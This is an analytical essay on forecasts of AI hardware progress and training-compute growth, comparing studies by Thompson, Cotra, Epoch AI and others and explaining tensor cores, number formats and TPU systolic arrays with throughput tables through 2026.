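The ranges come from fitting two curves to the same data. In one, performance rises in proportion to the chip's physical capabilities, and in the other it rises only with their logarithm. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that the proportional curve generally fitted speed better and the logarithmic curve generally fitted energy efficiency better. Their best guess for neural networks was therefore a further 3.4-fold gain in speed and a 2.7-fold gain in energy efficiency.

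These are small numbers for a field whose compute had been growing tenfold a year, but the evidence for AI was thin, covering only four years of work on two image-recognition networks. Fuchs and Wentzlaff acknowledged that a young field was harder to predict than a mature one. Design had contributed more in image recognition than in video or games, and they expected its contribution to level off as the field matured.

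The GPU results are also a poor guide to AI because they don't include any chips with tensor cores, NVIDIA's circuits for multiplying small matrices. The newest GPUs in the sample were from NVIDIA's Pascal generation, and tensor cores first appeared in the next generation, with the V100. Even if the sample had included the V100, tests of video-game frame rates would have shown little of what tensor cores could do.

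At least one of their physical limits was also too low. They gave the largest 5-nanometre GPU a power budget of 345 watts, but NVIDIA's H100, from that generation, uses 700 watts.

### Thompson's estimate of what accuracy costs

Fuchs and Wentzlaff asked how much more compute chips could supply. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, began with how much AI would need. They first worked out a theoretical minimum:

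1. A large neural network needs more parameters as it gets more training data, so the two grow together.
2. Training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so it grows as the square of the data.
3. Error falls at best with the square root of the data, so halving it takes four times as much data.
4. Halving the error therefore takes at least 4² = 16 times as much compute.

In theory, compute grows at least as the fourth power of performance, defined as one divided by the error rate. In practice, it appeared to grow much faster. Thompson and his co-authors reviewed 1,058 papers and compared the reported error rates with the compute used. For ImageNet, a standard test in which a model labels photographs, they found a ninth-power relationship, so halving the error took 2⁹ = 512 times as much compute. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent was 7 to nearly 14.

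That estimate counts the operations in a single pass through the network. When they instead multiplied the number of processors by processor speed and training time, the exponent was about 14. Their headline projection was that cutting ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would take 10⁵ times more compute and cost around $100 billion. That matches the steeper exponent, since (11.5 ÷ 5)¹⁴ ≈ 116,000, while an exponent of 9 would give only 1,800.

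The projection calculates the cost of all this compute on existing hardware, because Thompson and colleagues expected little help from new chips. Moving from CPUs to GPUs had already made neural networks about 35 times faster by 2012, but the researchers saw only "meager improvements from the last vestiges of Moore's Law" after that, and they wrote that further specialisation "faces diminishing returns". By their account, much of the growth in compute since 2012 had come from running more machines for longer. Among image-recognition models, AlexNet used two GPUs in 2012, ResNeXt-101 used eight for over ten days in 2017, and NoisyStudent used about 1,000 TPUs for six days in 2019. The cost of this kind of growth rises roughly in proportion to the compute, and they warned that it would soon become unaffordable and environmentally unsustainable.

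If compute per dollar doubled every two years, better chips alone would take 33 years to supply a 10⁵-fold increase. The argument therefore depends mostly on the exponent, which turned out to be unstable. In a 2022 revision covering 1,527 papers, Thompson and colleagues raised the operations-based exponent for ImageNet from 9 to about 12 but lowered the hardware-based one from 14 to 10.8. For object detection, the hardware-based exponent fell from about 50 to 16.

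The best ImageNet error had meanwhile dropped to 9%. The new fit put that result at about 10²³ FLOP, the same order of magnitude that the old fit had given for 11.5%. Under the old hardware exponent, the improvement should have taken about 30 times more compute, so either better methods accounted for a good part of it or the exponent was too high. Under the new fit, reaching 5% would take only 567 times more compute and cost around $1 billion.

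The researchers used these cost figures to show how much more efficient the methods or the hardware would have to become, and concluded that performance would otherwise stagnate. They did not expect anyone to pay such sums for a better ImageNet score. Gabriel Manso, one of the four, was still presenting the argument several years later, in a talk that the Computing Community Consortium (2024) summarised on its blog.

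However, the argument is incomplete as a forecast of training compute. A steep exponent means that each further improvement on a given test is expensive, but how much a company will pay depends on what the improvement is worth. The revised analysis left out models that generate language, because their output has no exact right answer to score, and the companies went on to spend the most on those models.

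### Hennessy and Patterson's case for specialised design

John Hennessy and David Patterson, who had won the Turing Award for their 1980s work on processor design, also thought general-purpose chips were highly unlikely to sustain significant rates of improvement. But they predicted "another golden age" for computer architecture over the next decade, in which specialised chips would deliver the gains that smaller transistors no longer could.

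They gave four reasons why a specialised chip does more with the same silicon. First, it can apply one instruction to many pieces of data at once, whereas a general-purpose processor uses much of its circuitry to control which instruction runs next. Second, it can manage its memory better. Reading from even a small on-chip cache takes about 200 times as much energy as adding two 32-bit integers, and software can plan most of a neural network's memory reads in advance. Third, it can use fewer bits per number. Fourth, programmers write for it in specialised languages that make the parallel structure of a calculation explicit.

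The argument's main example was Google's first TPU, which began running trained neural networks in 2015. Its central circuit multiplies 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products in every clock cycle. On six common Google workloads, the chip was 29 times faster than a general-purpose CPU and more than 80 times as energy-efficient.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff cite the same 80-fold gain, which is consistent with their finding that moving to a new type of chip brings a large improvement that does not recur. Bitcoin miners gained enormously by switching from CPUs to custom chips, but nearly all later progress came from better transistors. The 80-fold figure also compares a specialised chip, the first TPU, with a CPU, so it is a measure of the first step and little guide to how much the fifth generation of TPUs would improve on the fourth. Hennessy and Patterson's more general reasons were better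 evidence that gains would continue, since designers had not yet exhausted any of the four, but they did not estimate how long that would take. Both also had ties to Google's parent company, Alphabet, which made the chip they used as an example.

### Whether specialisation is a one-time gain

SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, attributes diminishing returns partly to what it calls computational confinement. Bitcoin mining is the clearest case, because every miner has to compute the same function, SHA-256, exactly, and once a good circuit for it exists, there is little left to improve. The other pattern it lists is massive parallelism. GPUs process graphics faster by adding processing elements, which takes more transistors and eventually runs into the same power limit as other chips.

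Neural networks share the second problem but are much less constrained. Designers of AI chips can change what the chip calculates as well as how it does so, because researchers can adapt the calculation to suit the chip, and a network can tolerate small errors in individual multiplications as long as the final model works.

A GPU can also be specialised more than once. For Fuchs and Wentzlaff, the large gain comes when users change platforms, say from FPGAs to custom chips. Matrix circuits brought a similar change inside a product that was still called a GPU. If each change is a one-time gain, progress can continue for as long as engineers find new ones, though each requires invention. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang’s Law*, an article on NVIDIA's blog, reports that NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally, sees the work of his more than 300 researchers this way. An earlier generation of engineers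 could instead rely on transistors becoming smaller and faster.

Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, describes a 1,000-fold rise over ten years in the speed at which a single NVIDIA chip runs trained models. He attributes a factor of only 2.5 to smaller transistors, 16 to number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, including those for matrices, and 2 to skipping zeros. These are peak speeds and don't account for price. His split also doesn't exactly match Fuchs and Wentzlaff's, because they counted the whole physical budget, including a larger chip and a higher power limit, separately from design. Even so, a 400-fold gain from everything except the manufacturing process is hard to reconcile with the idea that design had little room left to improve.

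Using shorter number formats still leaves a limit on how far specialised chips can improve. Starting from 32 bits, a designer can halve the length of a number only five times before reaching a single bit, and training will probably become unreliable well before that.

### What the studies assumed about number formats

The pessimists had noticed the largest item on Dally's list, lower-precision arithmetic, but hardly counted it. Fuchs and Wentzlaff mention the TPU's 8-bit arithmetic as an example of "simplification", one of their three basic methods of specialisation. But they derived the theoretical limits of those methods by assuming that every variable had a fixed size. In their simulations of 16 applications, simplification saved energy without making the chip faster.

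Using shorter numbers can reduce the energy each operation takes and increase the number of operations a chip performs per second. Mark Horowitz published estimates in 2014, which Dally reproduces, that one multiplication takes 3.7 picojoules for 32-bit floating-point numbers, 1.1 for 16-bit ones and 0.2 for 8-bit integers. Circuits for shorter numbers are also smaller, so a designer can fit more of them on the same chip and run them within the same power limit, even if the transistors don't improve.

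Thompson and his co-authors left out number formats in a different way. If a paper named the chip but not its speed, they looked up its 32-bit rating. The V100 performs about eight times as many operations per second in 16-bit matrix arithmetic as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Their method would therefore count two runs on the same chips for the same number of days as equal, even if one used 16-bit arithmetic and did several times as much work. They discussed using fewer bits as a way to compress a network, but noted that much of the research on compression dealt with running trained models and did not reduce the computation needed for training.

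This omission has a limited effect on the paper's conclusion because, with a ninth-power relationship, eight times as much compute reduces the error rate by only about a fifth, from 11.5% to 9.1%. It matters more for anyone who used the paper's view of hardware to estimate how fast training compute could grow, since the standard method counts a lower-precision operation as a full operation.

Hennessy and Patterson included lower numerical precision among their reasons for optimism, and Hennessy lists "eliminate unneeded accuracy" in his lecture slides. They described 4-, 8- and 16-bit integers as normal for running finished models but were more cautious about training, saying only that 32 bits was enough and 16 often worked. Developers later trained models with 8 bits or fewer.

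### How much the dispute could move a stall

In the cost calculation based on OpenAI's figures, a nearly 300-fold difference in assumed chip improvement changes the time until spending reaches its ceiling by little more than two years. The calculation starts from $5 million of hardware in 2018, with compute doubling every 3.4 months, and ends at $1 trillion. If chips kept the same price and gained only the 3.4-fold that Fuchs and Wentzlaff projected for neural networks, spending would reach the ceiling after 5.5 years. If chips instead became 1,000 times faster at the same price, it would take 7.8 years.

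On the slower trend of fivefold growth a year, the same two assumptions give 8.3 and 11.9 years. Hardware matters more on slower trends because each doubling of performance per dollar sustains growth for longer, so forecasters who used them had more reason to measure how quickly chips were improving.

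## Forecasts drawn from GPU price and performance trends

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, she first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 techniques, using biological comparisons such as the computation in a human brain. She then projected how much compute a developer could buy each year, which depended on hardware prices, willingness to spend and better algorithms. For this she needed a rate of hardware improvement that would hold for decades. Her median date was about 2052.

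### Cotra's hardware assumptions

Three numbers described the hardware:

- Starting point: a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020.
- Rate: the price of compute halved every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025.
- Limit: a dollar would never buy more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

Getting from the 2025 price to the limit takes 21 doublings, or 53 years, so the price would stop falling around 2078. For spending, Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. If that economy is the United States and it grows 3% a year, spending reaches the ceiling around 2042. Multiplying the two growth factors gives the path of training compute:

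| Period | Spending, growth per year | Compute per dollar, growth per year | Training compute, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to about 2042 | 1.41× | 1.32× | 1.87× |
| About 2042 to 2078 | 1.03× | 1.32× | 1.36× |
| After 2078 | 1.03× | None | 1.03× |

Cotra was forecasting AI timelines and did not set out to predict a stall, but her inputs include several slowdowns, the first after 2025. In her forecast, a $1 billion training run in 2025 would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so compute would have grown 4.2-fold a year since GPT-3. After that, it would less than double each year.

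*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, by Matthew Barnett, quotes Cotra's three reasons for the 2.5-year halving time. Compute per dollar had doubled only every three to four years between 2008 and 2018, and she thought recent data was probably more informative. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and had survived changes in the underlying technology. A technical adviser had also told her that NVIDIA's new A100 was so much better than the V100 that a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years might fit.

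Barnett found the second reason weak and the third even weaker. He expected prices to keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips neared their physical limits, and thought there was about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. If the price halves every 3.5 years instead of every 2.5, compute is 52 times as expensive after 50 years. He also objected that Cotra had entered each rate as a single number, so her final distribution left out her uncertainty about the rates.

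One reader replied to Barnett that the price of compute for large AI runs could fall faster than the price of computing in general, perhaps for ten years, because of AI chips, better networking and lower precision. Few people expected that at the time. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting competitions, answered similar questions. Their median answers implied that the price would halve every 4.1 years, and even the most optimistic answers implied 2.6 years.

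In 2022 Cotra revised her starting point and left the halving time alone. She had begun with a V100 that rented for about $1 an hour and ran at a third of its peak, which gives 125 × 10¹² × ⅓ × 3,600 = 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. She now made three corrections:

- The A100 provided about 2.5 times as much compute per dollar.
- Large companies paid about 2.5 times less than the rental price.
- Utilisation had risen to perhaps 50%, a gain of 1.5 times.

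Together these come to a factor of 9.4, or eight years of progress at her own rate. The starting point therefore mattered more for any forecast about the 2020s than her dispute with Barnett over the slope. She also now thought that the money going into chip research might push hardware ahead of its old trend. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, she came close on compute per dollar but badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

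### Epoch AI's measurement of the trend

The data behind this argument were poor. Published estimates of the doubling time for price-performance ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, and some used only a handful of chips. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu merged two datasets for Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, producing a much larger sample of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and NVIDIA had released between 2006 and 2021. They left out older chips, whose specifications they could not check and which predated general-purpose computing on GPUs. They calculated price-performance by dividing each chip's peak 32-bit (FP32) throughput by its price, without adjusting for tensor cores.

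| Group | GPUs | Doubling time of FLOP/s per dollar | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, 32-bit | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 |
| GPUs common in machine learning, 32-bit | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54 to 3.13 |
| Best-value GPU of each month, 32-bit | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54 to 3.52 |
| GPUs with a 16-bit rating, 16-bit | 91 | 2.30 years | 1.69 to 3.62 |

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated that GPU price-performance doubles about every 2.5 years, almost the same as Cotra's figure, and considered a doubling time below two years or above three implausible. They distrusted the faster rate for machine-learning GPUs because laboratories had probably started buying better chips over the years, which would make the trend steeper even if those chips were not improving faster than other GPUs.

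The data also showed no sign of "Huang's law", the claim by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, equivalent to doubling every 1.1 years.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used 32-bit figures for the rest of the study because the 16-bit and 32-bit trends did not differ significantly. But the interval in the last row of the table, 1.69 to 3.62 years, is too wide to show that the two trends were the same. The trends could still differ enough to matter over a decade.

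AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) had already found such a gap. It estimated that the price of an operation took about 17 years to fall tenfold in 32-bit arithmetic, 10 years in 16-bit arithmetic and 5 years for 16-bit fused multiply-adds. A fused multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third in one step, an operation that tensor cores do in bulk. Epoch AI quotes a slightly slower rate for the fused operations, a doubling in performance per dollar every 1.8 years, and set it aside because it came from nine data points. That was a fair objection, but 1.8 years also lies inside Epoch AI's own interval for 16-bit arithmetic.

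### A date for the end of GPU progress

A historical trend cannot show when progress will stop, so Hobbhahn and Besiroglu next modelled the limit directly. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* uses 1,948 GPUs from the same years and explains the speed of each with two properties, its number of cores and its process size. Process size is the manufacturer's label for a generation of chips, such as "7 nanometres". It no longer measures any particular part of the transistor, but historically it has shrunk in step with the parts that matter. The fitted equation is

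log₁₀ (FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀ (cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀ (process size in nanometres)

The two trends then account for the growth in performance as follows:

- Cores doubled every 2.7 years: 0.111 tenfold steps a year × 0.92 = 0.102
- Process size halved every 4.8 years: 0.063 steps a year × 0.40 = 0.025
- Performance: 0.127 steps a year, or a doubling every 2.4 years

Each trend has a limit. Transistors cannot shrink much below 0.7 nanometres, since a silicon atom is 0.43 nanometres across, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu thought that heat or quantum effects would probably stop the shrinking sooner. Their estimate of the limit was uncertain, with a midpoint of about 1.5 nanometres. A manufacturer that made 7-nanometre chips in 2020 would reach that size after 2.2 halvings, or 10.6 years, close to the model's median date of 2030.

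Designers could then add cores only by using fewer transistors in each one. The lowest count for any GPU in the data was 600,000 transistors per core, while GPUs used for machine learning had at least 2.4 million. In the model, the median date at which this second source of growth runs out is 2033. Across 1,000 simulated paths, progress ended between 2027 and 2035.

Other forecasts for transistors alone gave similar dates. Epoch AI cites a 2022 industry roadmap that projected transistor shrinking would level off around 2028. The forecast period has not begun, so the dates cannot be checked yet.

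The model's predicted performance ceiling, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic without tensor cores, is easier to judge. NVIDIA released the H100 in October 2022, and its tensor cores reach 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Laboratories were already training in 16 bits, so a chip on sale had reached, in the format they used, the top of a range predicted for the 2030s. The prediction may still prove correct for 32-bit arithmetic, but 32-bit performance no longer limited AI training.

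Hobbhahn and Besiroglu wrote that the model could also fail if manufacturers stacked transistors in three dimensions, if architects built leaner cores than any in the data, or if miniaturisation slowed before it reached a physical limit. They did not expect larger chips to help much, because a chip with twice the area also costs more.

*Predicting GPU performance* was originally meant to forecast computation per dollar, but the researchers found prices too hard to estimate, as they told a reader of the forum version. The study gives one price figure, 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar at the performance ceiling, assuming constant prices and chips that last three years. This appears to be a mistake. A chip running at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for three years performs about 10²² to 10²³ operations in total, and the calculation never divides by the chip's price. At $10,000 a chip, the answer would be 10¹⁸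 to 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar, at least 100,000 times below Cotra's limit. Her limit also allowed for specialised chips and cheaper production, but the gap is far too wide for the two forecasts to be compatible.

### What 32-bit measurements leave out

A year later, Epoch AI filled gaps in its earlier series with *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covers 47 accelerators that researchers had used in notable AI work since 2010, including Google's TPUs. In 32-bit arithmetic, the results were similar to earlier ones, with peak throughput doubling every 2.3 years and computation per dollar every 2.1 years.

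Epoch AI then compared each chip's speed in other number formats with the same chip's 32-bit speed. For each format, it left out chips without dedicated support.

| Format | Average speed relative to 32-bit | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| TF32, NVIDIA's shortened 32-bit format, on tensor cores | 5× | 7× |
| 16-bit floating point on tensor cores | 8× | 15× |
| 8-bit integers on tensor cores | 13× | 30× |

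An eightfold gain is three doublings, which would take seven years at the 32-bit rate. Shorter numbers explain only part of the gain, since halving their length should roughly double the speed. Epoch AI also credits new matrix instructions and reduced data movement, and it notes that designers may have optimised the H100 for these formats. Only eight accelerators in the sample had a tensor-core rating for 16-bit floating point, too few to fit a trend.

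The choice of number format can change which chip ranks first. In 32-bit arithmetic, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, offered the most computation per dollar of any chip in the study. In 4-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA's RTX 4090 offered about ten times as much computation per dollar as the Radeon. NVIDIA's L40 was the fastest chip in 32-bit arithmetic, at 90 TFLOP/s, ahead of the H100 that companies were buying to train their largest models.

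### When the format changes the level and when it changes the slope

Comparing chips by their peak speeds in different number formats can make a large improvement look like a decline. The H100's peak is about 66 TFLOP/s in 32-bit and 989 in 16-bit matrix operations. At 30% utilisation, training GPT-3 would take 12,000 H100-days based on the 16-bit peak, but 184,000 based on the 32-bit peak. The same calculation gives 97,000 days for the V100, a chip five years older, using its 16-bit peak.

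If every chip were 15 times faster in 16-bit arithmetic than in 32-bit, the choice of format would affect the level of the trend but not the growth rate. The growth rates differ when the ratio between the two speeds changes during the period. The table compares 16-bit peaks for three successive NVIDIA chips, taken from *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, with the chips' 32-bit ratings.

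| Chip | 32-bit peak | 16-bit matrix peak | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 15.7 TFLOP/s | 125 TFLOP/s | 8 |
| A100 (2020) | 19.5 TFLOP/s | 312 TFLOP/s | 16 |
| H100 (2022) | 66 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s | 15 |

The ratio of 16-bit to 32-bit throughput doubled between the V100 and the A100. At the pace of improvement between those two chips, throughput would double every 2.3 years in 16-bit arithmetic but take almost ten years to double in 32-bit. Lohn and Musser compared these two chips when they concluded that hardware had barely improved since 2017. From the A100 to the H100, throughput grew at nearly the same rate in both formats, slightly faster in 32-bit. Over the five years from the V100 to the H100, it doubled about every 1.7 years in 16-bit arithmetic and every 2.4 in 32-bit.

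The measured rate of improvement also depends on the length of the period. Suppose chips double in speed every 2.3 years and also gain a single eightfold jump when designers add matrix circuits. Over a 15-year period that includes the jump, the average doubling time falls to 1.6 years. Over six years it falls to 1.1, which is Huang's law. An analyst who chose the six years around the jump would find a fast rate that could continue only if another jump of the same size came every six years.

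*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) objects that the figures behind Huang's law cover only recent chips and switch from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic along the way, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Holding the format fixed, the study finds that the throughput of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.44 years in 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.69 years in 32-bit, or growth of 62% and 51% a year. Both rates are well above the one Epoch AI found for GPUs in general, and restricting the sample to data-centre chips made more difference than changing the format. These rates measure only speed, and data-centre chips have also become more expensive.

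### Epoch AI's latest series

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) still charts Epoch AI's figures at 32-bit precision because every GPU has a comparable 32-bit rating, though it notes that newer chips often support faster formats. Using 32-bit ratings makes sense for comparing GPUs in general, but it understates the performance an AI laboratory gets for its money.

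Epoch AI now has a series that adjusts for the length of the numbers a chip uses, by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers gets the same score as before, so only gains beyond that count as progress. A laboratory counting FLOP in the usual way would credit the H100 with a 15-fold gain from using 16-bit matrix arithmetic instead of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, while this series counts the gain as 7.5-fold.

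The series also weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, whereas a 2022-style regression gives a little-known graphics card the same influence as the most popular data-centre chip. The estimate that price-performance has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, comes from this series and has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Comparing only the first and last points gives about 40% a year. The estimate depends heavily on one generation of chips, NVIDIA's Blackwell, because nearly all the growth came after mid-2024 and two Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, made up nearly 80% of spending in the last quarter of 2025.

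The choice of price affects the ranking as much as the format does. Epoch AI prices NVIDIA's chips at what customers pay, including NVIDIA's large margin, but prices Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e provides 3.3 times as much performance per dollar as the GB200, though an outside customer could not buy the TPU at that price. A separate Epoch AI series on leading data-centre hardware divides the price of a complete NVIDIA server by its eight GPUs, so the price per GPU includes networking and other parts.

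A longer comparison gives some support to the faster rate. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and performs about 200 times as well, a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar. Over roughly nine years, that is again a doubling every 1.7 years. The P100 had no tensor cores, so the gain includes the jump that came with them.

If price-performance had doubled every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed and the 2022 study found, it would have improved about 12-fold over those nine years, so the slower rate understates the improvement by a factor of three. In a forecast where training costs rise 3.1-fold a year, as in the reconstruction of Heim's, correcting a threefold understatement delays the stall by about one year.

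## Tensor cores and other matrix circuits

NVIDIA introduced tensor cores, its circuits for multiplying small matrices, with the V100 in 2017. Google's TPUs multiply matrices with larger circuits of a different design. Both suit AI because training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices.

### Why training is mostly matrix multiplication

A layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. If a token is represented as (1, 0, 2, 3) and the weights for one output are (2, 5, 1, −1), that output is 2 + 0 + 2 − 3 = 1. A layer with four outputs has four such sets of weights, which form the columns of a 4 × 4 matrix. Labs process many tokens at once, as the rows of a second matrix. Multiplying the two matrices gives every output for every token.

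The backward pass needs two more matrix products of the same size, one to compute how the error depends on the layer's inputs and the other to compute how it depends on the weights. It therefore takes 4 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 2 for the forward pass.

Matrix multiplication also reuses its inputs. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications but involves only 2n² numbers, so each number is used n times. A chip that fetches a number once and uses it many times avoids most data transfers.

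Some of the work in training does not fit this pattern. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, report that recommendation models, which look up entries in very large tables, took up 24% of training on Google's TPU v4 chips in October 2022, while transformers took up 57%. Google gave the chip separate circuits for the table lookups. Even a transformer has to rescale its numbers between matrix products, and faster matrix circuits do not speed up that step. If matrix products take 95% of the time on ordinary circuits and a new circuit does them eight times faster, the whole run becomes only 5.9 times faster. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, explain that Google designed its newest training chip, TPU 8t, to reduce such losses by doing more of this other work while the matrix circuits are busy.

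### What a tensor core does in one instruction

A V100 tensor core multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a third matrix:

D = A × B + C

D has 16 entries, and each takes four multiplications and four additions. The first is

d₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₃b₃₁ + a₁₄b₄₁ + c₁₁

The matrix C holds a running total, so the chip can build a large matrix product from 4 × 4 pieces. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled*, a tensor core completes all 64 multiply-adds, or 128 FLOP, in one clock cycle. An ordinary GPU core does one multiply-add per instruction, reading three numbers and writing one.

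| To calculate D | Ordinary core | Tensor core |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 64 | 1 |
| FLOP per instruction | 2 | 128 |
| Numbers read | 192 | 48 |
| Numbers written | 64 | 16 |

The table simplifies how programmers use the circuit. Workshop slides from OLCF (2018), the computing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, show a group of threads working together on a 16 × 16 matrix product, which requires 4,096 multiply-adds.

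Doing the same arithmetic with fewer instructions saves energy. Dally estimates that fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its data takes 30 picojoules on an older manufacturing process. A 16-bit multiply-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so an ordinary core uses 20 times as much energy preparing for the arithmetic as doing it. He estimates that the arithmetic in one matrix instruction takes 110 picojoules. If that instruction multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices, the total is 140 picojoules for 64 multiply-adds, or 2.2 picojoules each. An ordinary core uses 31.5 picojoules per multiply-add, about 14 times as much.

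At peak, the V100's 640 tensor cores together perform 81,920 FLOP per clock cycle, and its 5,120 ordinary cores perform 10,240. This eightfold ratio matches the ratio of matrix to 32-bit peak throughput on NVIDIA's datasheet. NVIDIA also says that the tensor cores added only modestly to the chip's area and power. If so, most of the extra throughput cost little to manufacture, though NVIDIA could still charge for it.

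### Systolic arrays

Google's first TPU spreads the cost of instructions and data over much larger blocks. Its matrix circuit is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that pass numbers to their neighbours at every clock cycle. The grid has 256 rows and 256 columns, and it works as follows:

1. The chip loads a 256 × 256 block of weights into the grid, one weight per cell.
2. A list of 256 inputs enters from the left, one input for each row of cells.
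3. Each cell multiplies the input by its weight and adds the product to the sum arriving from the cell above. It passes the input to the right and the new sum down.
4. The finished sums leave at the bottom.

Google's Tensor Processing Unit fetches each input once and uses it 256 times. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) explains that Google chose this design to save the energy of reading a large on-chip memory. A single 12-byte instruction can send a whole batch of inputs through the chip's grid of multiply-add circuits, and a batch of 200 takes 13 million multiply-adds. Control circuits take up only 2% of the chip.

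A large grid is less flexible than a small one. A 300 × 300 matrix of weights needs four 256 × 256 blocks and fills only 34% of their cells, whereas 4 × 4 blocks fit it exactly. The waste is small for large language models, whose layers are thousands of numbers wide.

The first TPU could only run trained models, and Google bought GPUs for training. The second generation, in 2017, could also train models, so Google and Nvidia both introduced matrix circuits for training that year.

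### Peak throughput from 2016 to 2026

The table below gives dense 16-bit peaks, which count only multiplications the chip performs. Since the A100, NVIDIA has also advertised figures twice as high for matrices in which half the numbers are zero in a regular pattern, because the chip can skip the zeros. Labs usually impose such a pattern on finished models, so the higher figures are of little use for estimating training speed.

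| Year | NVIDIA chip | Peak, TFLOP/s | Google chip | Peak, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | P100 (no matrix circuits) | 21 | – | – |
| 2017 | V100 | 125 | TPU v2 | 45 |
| 2018 | – | – | TPU v3 | 123 |
| 2020 | A100 | 312 | TPU v4 | 275 |
| 2022 | H100 | 989 | – | – |
| 2023 | – | – | TPU v5p | 459 |
| 2024 | B200 (two dies) | 2,250 | TPU v6e | 918 |
| 2025 | – | – | TPU7x, or Ironwood (two dies) | 2,307 |
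| 2026 | Rubin (two dies) | 4,000 | – | – |

The figures for TPU v5p and later come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, and those for earlier TPUs come from *Google TPUs Series*, a secondary source. A die is a single piece of silicon, and the newest chips join two dies in one package.

The B200's rating depends on the version. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) lists 10,000 TFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, assuming sparsity. Halving that figure to remove sparsity, and again to convert to 16-bit arithmetic, gives 2,500 TFLOP/s. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin's 4-bit training speed is 3.5 times Blackwell's, which implies the same peak. The table uses the lower rating, which applies to the version for standard eight-GPU servers.

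NVIDIA announced in November 2026 that racks of Rubin, the newest chip in the table, had shipped. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that they brought in $20 billion in their first quarter. NVIDIA's specifications list Rubin's 4,000 TFLOP/s as a dense figure.

Google still lists TPU 8t as "coming soon" and has given only its 4-bit peak, 12,600 TFLOP/s. If the chip's peak speed halves each time the number of bits doubles, its 16-bit peak would be about 3,150 TFLOP/s, or 1.4 times Ironwood's.

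News reports often compare chip speeds measured in different number formats. Wccftech (2025) described Ironwood as more than 16 times as fast as TPU v4, comparing Ironwood's 8-bit peak with TPU v4's 16-bit peak. In 16-bit arithmetic, Ironwood's peak is 8.4 times that of TPU v4.

### The jump in 2017 and the growth since

Peak throughput rose 5.9-fold from the P100 to the V100, in about a year. NVIDIA advertised a 12-fold gain, but it compared the V100's 16-bit matrix arithmetic with the P100's 32-bit arithmetic. The 12-fold figure implies that the P100 reached about 10.4 TFLOP/s in 32 bits, so the V100's ordinary cores, at 15.7 TFLOP/s, were 1.5 times as fast. The tensor cores supplied the remaining factor of 3.9 in the 5.9-fold gain.

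Later chips improved more steadily:

- V100 to A100: 2.5-fold in three years, or 1.36-fold a year
- A100 to H100: 3.2-fold in two years, or 1.78-fold a year
- H100 to B200: 2.3-fold in two years, or 1.51-fold a year
- B200 to Rubin: 1.8-fold in two years, or 1.33-fold a year

Peak throughput grew 18-fold in the seven years from NVIDIA's V100 to its B200, or 1.5-fold a year. Google's chips improved at almost the same rate, 19-fold in the seven years from TPU v3 to Ironwood. Extending NVIDIA's series to Rubin gives 1.47-fold a year, a doubling every 1.8 years. Starting that extended series one chip earlier, with the P100, would raise the rate to 1.69-fold a year, but this would include the one-time jump in 2017.

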